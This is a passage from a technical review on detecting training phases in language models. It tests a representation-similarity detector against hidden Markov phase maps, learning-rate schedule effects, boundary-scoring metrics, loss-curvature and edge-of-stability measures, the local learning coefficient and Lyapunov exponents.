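| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M, without two outliers | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

For the four smaller sizes, the phase boundaries from different seeds fall within a few thousand steps of each other, out of 143,000. This consistency alone doesn't establish that the phases are real, because a hidden Markov model can also divide a perfectly smooth curve. Replacing K equal pieces of a straight line with their averages accounts for 1 − 1/K² of the variance, or 96% for five pieces. In the 14M model, the last four states each lasted between 33,000 and 36,000 steps. We would expect such similar lengths if the hidden Markov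 model were dividing a steady drift, although the lengths were less even at the other sizes.

The two outliers among the 410M runs are more informative. Both had sudden loss spikes, and only their maps show a run returning to an earlier state. They entered the third state early and never made the usual move to the fourth, and they began to deviate long before their accuracy worsened. All the runs shared a learning-rate schedule, so the schedule can't explain why these two differed.

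It is less clear that the labels could be used to detect trouble early enough to act on it. Van der Wal and colleagues used the time spent in each state to predict the final accuracy of the 410M runs, and explained 99% of the variation. But a fit that close is easy to get with only ten runs, two of them extreme. The prediction also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested whether the order of the training data changes the phases. They trained Pythia models on the same text in random order and in three orders sorted by the age at which people learn the words, word frequency or the variety of verbs. They then fitted hidden Markov models with 1 to 20 states to the runs of the 14M-parameter model from all four orders together. The five-state model scored best on both BIC and AIC, a related criterion that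 penalizes extra parameters less.

Runs with all four data orders went through the same sequence of states but spent different amounts of time in them. Sorting by word frequency lengthened one middle phase, and the other two sorted orders lengthened a later one. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that data order changes how long phases last without creating new ones. The evidence is stronger for the differences in duration than for the shared sequence. The runs had the same learning rates at the same steps, so the schedule could have contributed to the shared sequence, but it could not by itself have made one data order stay in a phase longer than another.

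### Why a falling learning rate looks like stability

For similarity curves, the effect of the schedule can be calculated. Let a be the activation fingerprint at one checkpoint and r the distance it moves at right angles to a before the next checkpoint, as a fraction of a's length. The angle between the two fingerprints is then about r radians, and because the cosine of a small angle is about 1 minus half its square,

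1 − s ≈ r²/2.

A movement of 10% gives a similarity of 0.995. If the representations respond in proportion to small weight changes, and the weight changes are proportional to the learning rate η, then r = c · η, where c measures how strongly the representations respond at a given rate. So

1 − s ≈ c² · η² / 2.

A phase detector should find changes in c, but it can measure only the product of c and the learning rate η. If η halves while c stays the same, 1 − s falls to a quarter of its previous value.

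Consider a schedule like McEntire's, with 100 warm-up steps followed by a cosine decay that reaches zero at step 2,000. After the warm-up, the rate as a fraction of its peak is

½ · (1 + cos(π · (t − 100)/1,900)).

At step 1,500 this is 0.16. If the similarity was 0.96 at the peak rate, 1 − s falls from 0.04 to 0.04 × 0.16², or about 0.001, and the similarity rises to 0.999. With a threshold of 0.99, the label is now "stable", although the network responds to training as it did before. Even if c tripled, the similarity would drop only to 0.991, and the label would still be "stable".

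In this example, the similarity crosses 0.99 at step 1,050, when the rate is half its peak. If several seeds had similarities between 0.955 and 0.965 at the peak rate, their crossings would all fall between steps 1,008 and 1,085. These boundaries would be within about 40 steps of step 1,050, similar to the 50 steps that McEntire reports, but only because the seeds share a schedule.

Measurements on real models fit this account. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read linguistic information from the representations and measured how far the classifiers' directions turned between checkpoints. They note that this turning "roughly follows the learning rate schedule", peaking around the end of warm-up and then declining. *ULPack* (2026), which describes a method for compressing series of checkpoints, similarly reports that the changes in Pythia-70M's weights between checkpoints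 became easier to compress as the learning rate decayed, mostly after about step 70,000. Neither result separates the effect of the schedule from that of learning itself, which also slows down over a run. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own data, where the learning rate and the amount still to learn fell together.

### Where the calculation fails

The formula for r assumes small movements. When r is 1, for instance, 1 − s is 0.29 rather than 0.5. The formula also assumes that updates shrink in proportion to the learning rate, which may not hold early in training because gradients and weights are changing quickly. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) describes an initial period of irregular updates, and *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024) notes that the same update turns a small weight vector further than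 a large one.

Over long runs, weight decay weakens the effect of the schedule. *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* explains that, where normalisation makes the length of a weight vector irrelevant to the output, weight decay brings that length towards an equilibrium. With Adam-like updates, the equilibrium length is proportional to √η, so the relative size of an update is too. If the learning rate falls slowly enough for the length to stay near equilibrium, 1 − s is then proportional to η rather than η². In the example, the similarity at step 1,500 would be 0.994 instead of 0.999, which is still above the threshold. Reaching equilibrium takes roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps, where λ here is the weight decay strength. For McEntire's settings that is a million steps, far longer than the runs. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, it is about 17,000.

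The same weaker relation holds when the weights have stopped making progress and bounce around inside a valley of the loss surface. The learning rate η then determines the width of the region they cover, and under simple assumptions the squared distance between two checkpoints far apart in training is proportional to η.

McEntire's results also suggest that the learning-rate schedule can't explain every label. If the learning rate decayed to zero, it was below 5% of its peak for the last 250 steps, and 1 − s should have been less than 0.3% of its earlier value. Qwen should have been labeled stable at several checkpoints near the end of each run, but on average it was labeled stable at only one. Perhaps the upper threshold was extremely strict, or the learning rate did not decay all the way to zero.

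### The interval between checkpoints

The spacing of the checkpoints changes s as well, by an amount that depends on how the network moves. In steady drift, successive steps point the same way, so twice as many steps cover twice the distance and 1 − s quadruples. In random wandering, the steps partly cancel. Twice as many then cover only √2 times the distance, and 1 − s doubles. For a network with a similarity of 0.99 at 50-step intervals:

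| Interval in steps | Steady drift | Random wandering |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

With thresholds of 0.90 and 0.99, the same drifting network is labeled "stable" at intervals of 25 steps and "chaotic" at intervals of 200, so a threshold is meaningful only for the interval it was set for.

*ULPack* suggests that random wandering of the weights is more common than steady drift late in training. On Pythia-1.4B, each doubling of the interval, from 1,000 up to 10,000 steps, added 0.42–0.55 bits per weight to the compressed changes. The number of bits roughly tracks the logarithm of the size of the change, so steady drift would add one bit per doubling and random wandering half a bit. The weights of this model therefore mostly wandered at these intervals, but its representations may have behaved differently. One can check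 by computing s at two spacings. If doubling the interval quadruples 1 − s, the representations are drifting, and if it only doubles 1 − s, they are wandering.

Uneven spacing between checkpoints can create a phase boundary by itself. *Representational drift in a code model* tracks which neurons represent particular programming constructs. Twelve constructs at first appeared to settle at 1.527 trillion tokens, but only because the last checkpoints of the run were closer together. The corrected rule requires results at two different spacings to agree and the change to last for two further checkpoints. Dividing the change by the number of steps would not have solved the problem, because the two were not proportional. The public Pythia checkpoints pose the same risk, since the gaps between them double until step 512 and then settle at 1,000 steps.

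### Removing the effect of the schedule

The easiest correction is to divide the movement of the representations by the movement of the weights over the same interval:

response = √(2(1 − s)) / (‖change in weights‖ / ‖weights‖).

Suppose the weights in the example move by 2% of their length between checkpoints at the peak. The response, which is the representation change divided by the weight change, is then 0.28/0.02, or 14. At step 1,500 the representations move by 0.046 and the weights by 0.0032, which again gives about 14, so the false transition disappears. Dividing by the measured weight change is better than dividing by the scheduled learning rate, because the same rate can produce different amounts of change. Computing the ratio separately for each weight matrix also prevents the largest matrices from hiding the others. Near the end of a decay, both changes are tiny and rounding errors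 can dominate the ratio.

Another option is to compare checkpoints separated by equal distance travelled instead of equal numbers of steps. For a network that drifts steadily, the sum of the learning rates is a reasonable measure of distance. In the example, the learning rates over the whole run add up to the equivalent of 1,000 steps at the peak rate, but the last 500 steps contribute only 27.5 of these. If each comparison covers the equivalent of 50 peak steps, there are 20 comparisons, and the last one spans about 610 actual steps. The detector loses most of its time resolution at the end of the run, where it already had little information. For a network that wanders, one can sum the squared rates instead, or wait until the weights have moved a fixed distance from the last checkpoint compared.

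The most direct test is to remove the learning-rate schedule by copying the network at several checkpoints, training each copy briefly at the same constant rate, and comparing the copies' similarities. Ten copies trained for 50 steps each would add 25% to the compute of a 2,000-step run. Suddenly raising the rate late in training disturbs the network, so each copy needs time to settle before measurement begins. *Representational drift in a code model* proposes a more thorough test, which trains one model twice on the same data, once at a constant rate and once at a decaying rate. A Warmup-Stable-Decay schedule already holds the rate constant during its long middle part, so no extra training is needed there.

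Researchers who already plan to train several seeds could give them schedules of different lengths. In the example, extending the decay to step 4,000 would move the false boundary from step 1,050 to step 2,050, but it would not move a boundary that depends only on how much data the network has processed.

### Scoring the labels

Testing a detector requires reference labels that do not come from s. They could come from another measurement or from a planted event, such as a switch to different training data at a known step. Van den Burg and Williams warn against running a detector first and then looking for known events near the boundaries it found. Enough happens during training that one can nearly always find an event near a boundary.

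Plain accuracy is misleading because the labels are unevenly distributed. In McEntire's GPT-2 runs, about 24 of the 39 labels were "transition". If those were the reference labels, a detector that always answered "transition" would be right 62% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A detector that always gives the same label gets a κ of 0. A detector that used each of the three labels as often as the reference does, and agreed with the reference 80% of the time, would get 0.60, because the two would agree about 50% of the time by chance.

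A detector can get a high kappa (κ) just by following the training schedule. Suppose the reference has 25 transition checkpoints followed by 14 stable ones. A detector that ignores the network and switches from transition to stable after the 22nd checkpoint labels 92% of the checkpoints correctly and has a κ of 0.84. A useful detector has to beat a baseline of this kind whose switching point is taken from other runs. If the test runs have different schedules, the baseline should also use the learning rate, not just the step number.

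Van den Burg and Williams recommend scoring boundaries by precision, the share of detected boundaries that are real, and recall, the share of real boundaries that the detector finds. Accuracy over all positions does not work, because with two boundaries among 39 positions, a detector that never finds one is right 95% of the time. For precision and recall, a detection counts as correct if it falls within a set margin of a real boundary, and two detections near the same boundary count only once. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) gives an example with two real boundaries and three detections. The detector finds both real boundaries, so recall is 1, precision is 2/3, and their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.8.

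The margin has to suit the length of the series. Van den Burg and Williams used a margin of five positions on either side of a boundary. In a series of 39 positions, that covers 11, so a random guess would hit a given boundary up to 28% of the time. A margin of one position reduces this to 8%. Reporting the average boundary error in steps also shows how early or late the detector tends to be.

They also use a covering score, which measures how well the detected segments overlap the real ones. For the clock above, the first real segment overlaps its counterpart by 22/25 and the second by 14/17. Averaging these overlaps, weighted by segment length, gives a score of 0.86. A method that finds no boundary still scores 0.54, so this score needs a baseline too.

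All of these scores should come from runs that were not used to choose the thresholds, the penalty or the number of states. Uncertainty estimates should also treat each run as a single observation, because neighbouring checkpoints are far from independent. Five runs with 39 labels each therefore provide only five independent tests of where a boundary falls.

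## Checking the labels against loss curvature

Loss curvature is an obvious source of reference labels for a similarity detector, although McEntire did not measure it. Unlike consecutive similarity, curvature has a threshold that follows from theory.

### Where the limit of 2/η comes from

Suppose a network has a single weight x and the loss is L(x) = ½ · a · x². The slope is a · x, and the second derivative, or curvature, is a. One step of gradient descent then gives

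x(t+1) = x(t) − η · a · x(t) = (1 − η · a) · x(t).

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η · a. The distance shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so a must be below 2/η. With a curvature of 20 and a learning rate of 0.09, the factor is −0.8. The weight jumps across the minimum at every step but lands closer each time, and after ten steps it is at 11% of its original distance. With a learning rate of 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the weight is 6.2 times as far away as at the start.

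With many weights, the Hessian takes the place of a. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. Along each eigenvector, gradient descent behaves like a separate one-weight problem, with the eigenvalue as the curvature. If the curvatures are 20 and 1, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.11 diverges in the first direction and converges in the second. The largest eigenvalue, called the Hessian sharpness, therefore determines whether gradient descent is stable at a given learning rate.

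### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

A real loss is only approximately quadratic, and only near the current weights. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tested how well the rule describes real networks in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). They trained image classifiers with gradients computed on the whole training set, which removes the noise from random batches, and tracked the sharpness.

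Sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η, a pattern called progressive sharpening. In a convolutional network trained with steps small enough to approximate continuous descent, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

At ordinary learning rates, the sharpness reaches the limit first. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, it rose to the limit of 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction. The swings grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later. Training then continued at the edge of stability, where the sharpness stayed at or just above the limit and the loss kept falling over long periods while bouncing up and down over short ones. On a quadratic loss, the swings would have kept growing forever.

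Cohen and colleagues also showed that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down. They trained a network at the edge with a limit of 200, then reduced the learning rate so that the limit became 300. The sharpness immediately started to rise and kept rising until the network was back at the edge.

Not every run goes through these phases. Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and with the cross-entropy loss used for classification it usually drops at the end of training. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that progressive sharpening happens only if the initial sharpness is below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate allows it to increase. A run with no boundary between sharpening and the edge of stability may therefore have been measured correctly.

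### The limit for Adam

Because Adam divides each weight's step by roughly the square root of its average squared gradient, the relevant curvature has to include the same division. If P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors and H is the Hessian, the preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of

P^(−1/2) · H · P^(−1/2).

The preconditioned curvature of a single weight is its curvature divided by its divisor. For example, a curvature of 50 and a divisor of 0.001 give a preconditioned curvature of 50,000.

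Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, worked out the limit by treating the divisors as fixed for a short time. It is

(2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁) · η),

where β₁ is the share of its old gradient average that Adam keeps at each step. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, the limit is 38/η, or 760,000 at McEntire's peak learning rate of 0.00005. In full-batch experiments with ordinary Adam, whose divisors keep changing, the preconditioned sharpness still settled at about this value.

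However, the raw sharpness usually kept rising. Adam can enter regions of higher curvature because its divisors adapt to them, whereas plain gradient descent would bounce out. A rise in raw sharpness doesn't show that an Adam run has become less stable, so a check on a language model trained with Adam needs to use the preconditioned sharpness.

### Measuring curvature with forward passes

The repeated multiplications used to find the Hessian sharpness gradually turn a random vector towards the direction of highest curvature. If the second-largest eigenvalue is 95% of the largest, each round removes only 5% of the remaining error along the second direction, so reducing that error to 1% of its initial size takes 90 rounds. Each multiplication also differentiates the gradient calculation, so it needs second derivatives, which fast attention code often lacks.

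The critical sharpness of Kalra and colleagues avoids second derivatives. If Δθ is the optimiser's update direction before multiplication by the learning rate, the critical learning rate η_c is the smallest η for which

L(θ − η · Δθ) > L(θ),

and the critical sharpness is 2/η_c. They find η_c with a search in two stages:

1. Start from a guess and double it until the loss exceeds its current value. If the first guess already raises the loss, halve it until the loss falls below that value. This gives an interval that contains η_c.
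2. Test the midpoint of the interval, keep the half that contains η_c, and repeat until the two ends differ by less than 1/16.

Suppose the true value of η_c is 0.0027 and the first guess is 0.001. The loss is lower than the current loss at 0.001 and 0.002 but higher at 0.004, so η_c lies between 0.002 and 0.004. Tests at 0.003, 0.0025, 0.00275 and 0.002625 narrow this to between 0.002625 and 0.00275. The midpoint is about 0.0027, which gives a critical sharpness of about 744. This took seven forward passes, not counting the one for the current loss. The next search can start from the previous answer, so it usually needs only five or six.

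### How critical sharpness differs from Hessian sharpness

Critical sharpness measures curvature along the update, not along the steepest direction. On a quadratic loss, moving a distance η along the update changes the loss by

−η · (Δθ · g) + ½ · η² · (Δθ · HΔθ),

where g is the gradient. The change is zero when η is 2 divided by (Δθ · HΔθ)/(Δθ · g), which Kalra and colleagues call the directional sharpness. For plain gradient descent, this is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The weight of each eigenvalue is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in its direction.

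In the example with curvatures of 20 and 1, a gradient with 10% of its squared length in the steep direction has a directional sharpness of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. A single step then lowers the loss at any learning rate below 0.69, even though repeated steps diverge at any rate above 0.1. If the whole gradient lies in the steep direction, the directional sharpness is 20, equal to the largest curvature.

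This difference can change where a phase boundary appears. Kalra and colleagues trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes. With full batches, Hessian sharpness climbed gradually to the limit, but critical sharpness stayed nearly constant for a while and then jumped. The growing swings probably explain the jump, because they add to the gradient's component in the steepest direction. A detector using critical sharpness would have missed the gradual sharpening and reported one abrupt transition. With smaller batches, all the measures rose gradually from the start.

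Preconditioned sharpness and critical sharpness agreed better in a transformer with about 100 million weights, trained with AdamW on a Warmup-Stable-Decay schedule. Both fell during the warm-up, levelled off while the learning rate was constant, and rose during the decay. Critical sharpness oscillated below the theoretical limit, as expected for an average that includes flatter directions.

### Curvature in a 7-billion-weight model

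Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Its developers trained it on 4 trillion tokens of mostly web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a more selective mix, a stage known as mid-training. Critical sharpness fell quickly at the start, then rose for the rest of pre-training and during mid-training. Kalra and colleagues present this as the first evidence of progressive sharpening at this scale.

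The learning rate fell over the same period, to about a fifth of its peak by the end of pre-training and then to zero in mid-training. A lower learning rate raises the limit on sharpness, so the OLMo-2 curve doesn't show whether sharpness would have kept rising if the learning rate had stayed constant. The curve also doesn't establish that the model was at the edge, because Kalra and colleagues measured sharpness with batches about 60 times smaller than those used in training, and batch size affects the limit.

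They also introduced a relative version of the measure, which is based on how far the model can move along an update computed from one dataset before the loss on another rises. When they computed OLMo-2 updates mostly from mathematics data, the relative sharpness for the original web text was about ten times that for other tasks, so even fairly small steps would have damaged what the model had learned from that text. The relative sharpness curves for the different tasks crossed when about 70% of the mix was web text. In training runs of 1 billion tokens, a share of about 60% gave a good balance between improving at mathematics and keeping general knowledge. Representation similarity can show that fine-tuning has changed a model, but it can't show in a comparable way which earlier abilities the next step would harm.

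### The cost of each method

How much less computation representation similarity takes than loss curvature depends on the number of probes and the size of the batch used to measure the loss. Suppose we measure a model every 50 steps as it trains on batches of 512 sequences. Assume the probes are as long as the training sequences, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, and multiplying a vector by the Hessian takes as much as six forward passes. Fifty training steps then take as much computation as 50 × 512 × 3 = 76,800 forward passes on single sequences.

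| Measurement | Equivalent forward passes | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, 100 probes | 100 | 0.1% |
| Similarity, 1,000 probes | 1,000 | 1.3% |
| Critical sharpness, 64 sequences, 6 tests | 384 | 0.5% |
| Critical sharpness, 512 sequences, 6 tests | 3,072 | 4% |
| Hessian sharpness, 64 sequences, 100 rounds | 38,400 | 50% |

Critical sharpness takes less computation than a similarity score with 1,000 probes if 64 sequences are enough to measure the loss, but about three times as much if the loss needs the full batch. Either way, the difference is at most a few per cent of the training computation, so saving computation is a weak reason to prefer similarity to critical sharpness.

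For checkpoints that someone else has published, representation similarity still takes clearly less computation than critical sharpness. Measuring critical sharpness requires the optimiser's update, and developers often release the weights without the optimiser's state. For OLMo-2, Kalra and colleagues had to rebuild Adam's averages by computing gradients for 100 steps without changing the weights. They then averaged the critical learning rate over another 100 steps. With their batches of 16 sequences and six tests at each measured step, that takes as much computation as 100 × 16 × 3 + 100 × 16 × (3 + 6) = 19,200 forward passes per checkpoint. A fingerprint from 1,000 probes of the same length would need about a nineteenth of that and no gradients.

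### The two signals can point to different phases

A falling learning rate raises consecutive similarity, as the earlier calculation showed. In Kalra and colleagues' transformer, it also raised preconditioned sharpness. A similarity detector therefore labels the decay as increasing stability, while anyone who treats high curvature as a sign of instability would label it as decreasing stability.

Comparing the sharpness with its limit gives a third answer. Suppose a network trained with Adam stays at the edge while its learning rate falls to a fifth of its peak, and its representations move in proportion to the learning rate:

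| | Peak rate, 0.00005 | One fifth of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned sharpness | 760,000 | 3,800,000 |
| Sharpness divided by its limit | 1 | 1 |
| Consecutive similarity | 0.96 | 0.998 |

With a similarity threshold of 0.99, the label changes from "transition" to "stable". The sharpness has risen fivefold, but the ratio of sharpness to its limit has not changed. This ratio is the best of the three references for phase labels because it removes the most direct effect of the learning rate. Correlating s with the sharpness itself would be misleading, since the schedule alone could make both rise together.

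The ratio doesn't always stay at 1, however. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they built a quadratic approximation of the loss. Negative curvature would make this approximation diverge at every learning rate, so they added just enough upward curvature to cancel it. They then simulated the optimiser on the approximation at several learning rates. If the simulated weights diverged at a rate close to the one used in training, they counted the checkpoint as being at the edge.

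Many checkpoints were at the edge, but networks trained with small batches were not there after the early part of training. Networks also left the edge after a large drop in the learning rate and did not return in the rest of the run, though they did return after some smaller drops. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that small fully connected networks that were at the edge before a gradual learning rate decay were back at it afterwards. The two works differ in architecture, task and learning rate schedule, so it isn't clear which difference explains the different results.

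A similarity detector's agreement with curvature can depend on the learning rate schedule. If the learning rate drops far enough, s rises and the network leaves the edge of stability, so both measures support the label "stable". After a smaller drop, s can still rise above its threshold while the network returns to the edge, so the detector labels it "stable" but curvature doesn't support the label. A detector tested only on runs with large drops could therefore look much more accurate than it is.

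The comparison is fairer while the learning rate is constant, but the ratio may be flat during that period. A language model learns a great deal while its sharpness stays near the limit. If s changes sharply during this period and the ratio does not, we can't tell from curvature whether the detector has found a false boundary or a real change in the representations that doesn't affect stability.

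### Oscillations that a fixed interval can hide

At the limit, the factor 1 − η · a is −1, so a weight in the steepest direction crosses to the other side of the valley at one step and returns at the next. McEntire compares checkpoints 50 steps apart. Because 50 is even, this oscillation would be at the same point in both checkpoints, and s would not show it. Comparing checkpoints 51 steps apart as well would help reveal it. If s is clearly lower at 51 steps than at 50, the representations are probably oscillating.

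This check works best when the gradients contain little noise, and it may fail with other optimisers. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of Muon without momentum in language models with up to 1 billion weights. For plain gradient descent on a one-weight quadratic loss, three things happen together at the stability limit: the loss stops falling, each update exactly reverses the previous one, and the swings are about to grow. Under Muon, these three things no longer happen together.

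In their runs with 130 million weights, the curvature along the update reached the level at which the loss stops falling before a broader measure of sharpness reached 2/η. In those runs and the larger ones, consecutive updates were still far from exact reversal at that point, though larger batches brought them closer. Critical sharpness is defined by whether the loss rises after a single step, so under Muon, a value of 2/η would show that the loss is no longer falling from step to step, but not that the weights are swinging back and forth.

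### The timing of curvature and representation changes

*TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) tracks curvature and representations in the same runs, so it addresses whether the two change at similar times. The models were transformers with one, two and three layers, trained on 25,000 artificial sentences with exactly known grammatical and semantic structure. The study measured the intrinsic dimension of representations rather than their similarity between checkpoints, so it doesn't test a detector like McEntire's.

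Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the representations vary locally. The method estimates it from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each input's representation and its two nearest neighbours:

dimension = 1 / average of log(r₂/r₁).

If the second neighbour is always 10% further away than the first, the estimate is 1/0.095, or about 10.5. In spaces with more dimensions, the two distances tend to be closer to each other.

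The curvature score is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues divided by the square root of the effective number of directions that share the curvature. An eigenvalue sum of 40 spread evenly over four directions gives a score of 20, and the same sum in one direction gives 40. The score was approximated using the largest eigenvalues.

In all three models, the curvature score peaked early and then fell sharply, while the intrinsic dimension rose and levelled off. The two curves crossed at about step 5,000 in the largest model and after step 30,000 in the smallest. Aljaafari and colleagues interpret the crossing as a phase transition. Around the crossing in the largest model, small classifiers that predict semantic roles from the representations became temporarily less confident in one layer and more confident in the next.

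The step at which the two curves cross is a poor way to date a transition because the curves have different units. Multiplying the curvature score by ten would move the crossing without changing anything about the network. A better comparison would use the step at which each curve completes half of its total change, which doesn't depend on the units.

Curvature fell and representations reorganised over broadly the same part of training. Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and both changes could result from the rapid progress that networks make early on. In the medium-sized model, curvature spiked repeatedly throughout training, so a detector that treated every spike as a phase boundary would have found many more phases than the model's intrinsic dimension suggests. Removing the feed-forward layers made curvature more volatile but left the timing of the main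 transition roughly the same.

### The local learning coefficient

Sharpness describes only the direction in which the loss curves most, but the number of directions that barely affect the loss can also change during training. The local learning coefficient measures this by how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss decreases.

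For one weight w with loss w², the loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. The length of this interval is proportional to ε^(1/2), so dividing ε by 16 divides the length by 4. If the loss is w⁴, the length is proportional to ε^(1/4), so the same change only halves it. The exponents 1/2 and 1/4 are the coefficients. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes 0. In these simple cases the contributions add up, so the coefficient is somewhat like a count of the weights in use.

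The learning coefficient does not measure curvature. It is 1/2 for both w² and 100w², although the second loss curves 100 times as sharply. The loss w⁴ and a flat loss both have zero curvature at the minimum, but their coefficients are 1/4 and 0.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two small transformers. At each checkpoint they started several random walks from the current weights. Each step of a walk followed the gradient, added random noise and pulled the weights back towards the starting point. The estimate is

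nβ · (average loss during the walks − loss at the start),

where nβ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss restrains the walks. They used 21.7 for their language model, so an average increase in loss of 2 would give an estimate of about 43. If many directions leave the loss unchanged, the walks easily find settings with low loss and the estimate is small.

They placed the stage boundaries where the smoothed curve of estimates levelled off. For a language model with two layers and about 3 million weights, this gave five stages:

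| Steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow another |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Attention to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Continuing patterns from earlier in the text |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No clear change found |

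The second transformer learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its loss fell by only about 0.12, but its coefficient fell by 56. During this period the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. These changes would have been hard to detect from the loss curve alone.

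Hoogland and colleagues also computed the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and the sum of all its eigenvalues for the regression model, but these showed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000, curvature was falling while the coefficient was still rising. A similarity detector could therefore match the stages found with the coefficient but not those found with curvature, or the reverse, so anyone validating a detector has to specify which kind of phase it is meant to find.

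The coefficient is also an imperfect reference. In theory it applies only at a minimum of the loss, and a network partway through training is usually not at one. The stage boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints and the amount of smoothing. Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour after locating the stages, which makes a match easier to find. Repeating the training with different seeds provides stronger support for the stages. The first four language-model stages appeared in all five runs, although the last stage split into smaller ones in three of them.

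The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. Each language-model estimate used 20 walks of 200 steps with batches of 100 sequences, which takes as much computation as 1.2 million forward passes. A fingerprint with 1,000 probes needs only 1,000. The estimates for one run took about 200 GPU hours, though later runs used fewer walks and took only about two hours on a TPU, Google's specialised AI chip. Hoogland and colleagues have released their code, so one could retrain the small language model and test whether s changes near steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000.

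## Checking the labels by disturbing the weights

In the study of dynamical systems, a system is chaotic if tiny differences in its state grow exponentially. To test whether training is chaotic at a given step, one can change the weights slightly and measure how far the changed network moves away from the original as both continue training. This usually takes more compute than measuring curvature, but it tests the labels against the local Lyapunov exponent, for which McEntire proposes consecutive similarity as a proxy.

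### The Lyapunov exponent

Take two copies of a network whose weights are a small distance d(0) apart, and train both on the same data in the same order. If they are d(K) apart after K steps, the exponent is

λ = (1/K) · ln(d(K) / d(0)).

The copies separate if λ is positive and converge if it is negative. If the distance grows from 0.001 to 0.008 in 100 steps, then λ = ln(8)/100 ≈ 0.021, which means the distance grows by about 2.1% per step.

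The textbook exponent describes infinitely small differences over infinitely long times. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) points out that real copies start a finite distance apart, so the distance between them soon reaches the size of the region in which the weights move and can't keep growing exponentially. The estimate therefore depends on how many steps it covers. If the distance grows tenfold every 50 steps, from 0.000001 to 1, and then levels off, λ is 0.046 over the first 300 steps but 0.014 over the first 1,000.

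### Fast but insensitive, slow but sensitive

Consecutive similarity measures movement along one trajectory, while sensitivity measures the distance between two trajectories. These measures can give opposite results, as shown by two examples with a single weight and a learning rate of 0.1.

In a bowl with curvature 1, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. A weight that starts at 10 moves by 1 in the first step and is at 0.05 after 50 steps. A disturbance also shrinks by 10% a step, so a copy that starts at 10.01 is 0.00005 from the original after those 50 steps. The exponent is ln(0.9), or −0.105.

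A saddle is a point where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Along a direction with curvature −0.1, each step with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.01. A weight that starts 0.001 away has moved only 0.0006 after 50 steps. A disturbance to the weight also grows by 1% a step (an exponent of about 0.01), so it is about 145 times larger after 500 steps. It would grow by the same factor even if the weight started exactly at the saddle, where it would not move without the disturbance.

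Suppose the activation fingerprint in both examples is the vector (1, x), where x is the weight, and the detector compares checkpoints 50 steps apart using thresholds of 0.90 and 0.99. In the bowl, the first similarity is 0.15, so the detector labels it "chaotic". Near the saddle, the similarity stays above 0.998 for all 500 steps, so the detector always labels it "stable". Both labels contradict the exponents, which show that training is stable in the bowl and unstable near the saddle.

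The curvature check from the previous section would also miss the saddle. Kwok and colleagues note that a disturbance can grow because the curvature is very high (above 2/η) or because it is negative. Hessian sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, so it doesn't show whether any others are negative.

### The spawning test

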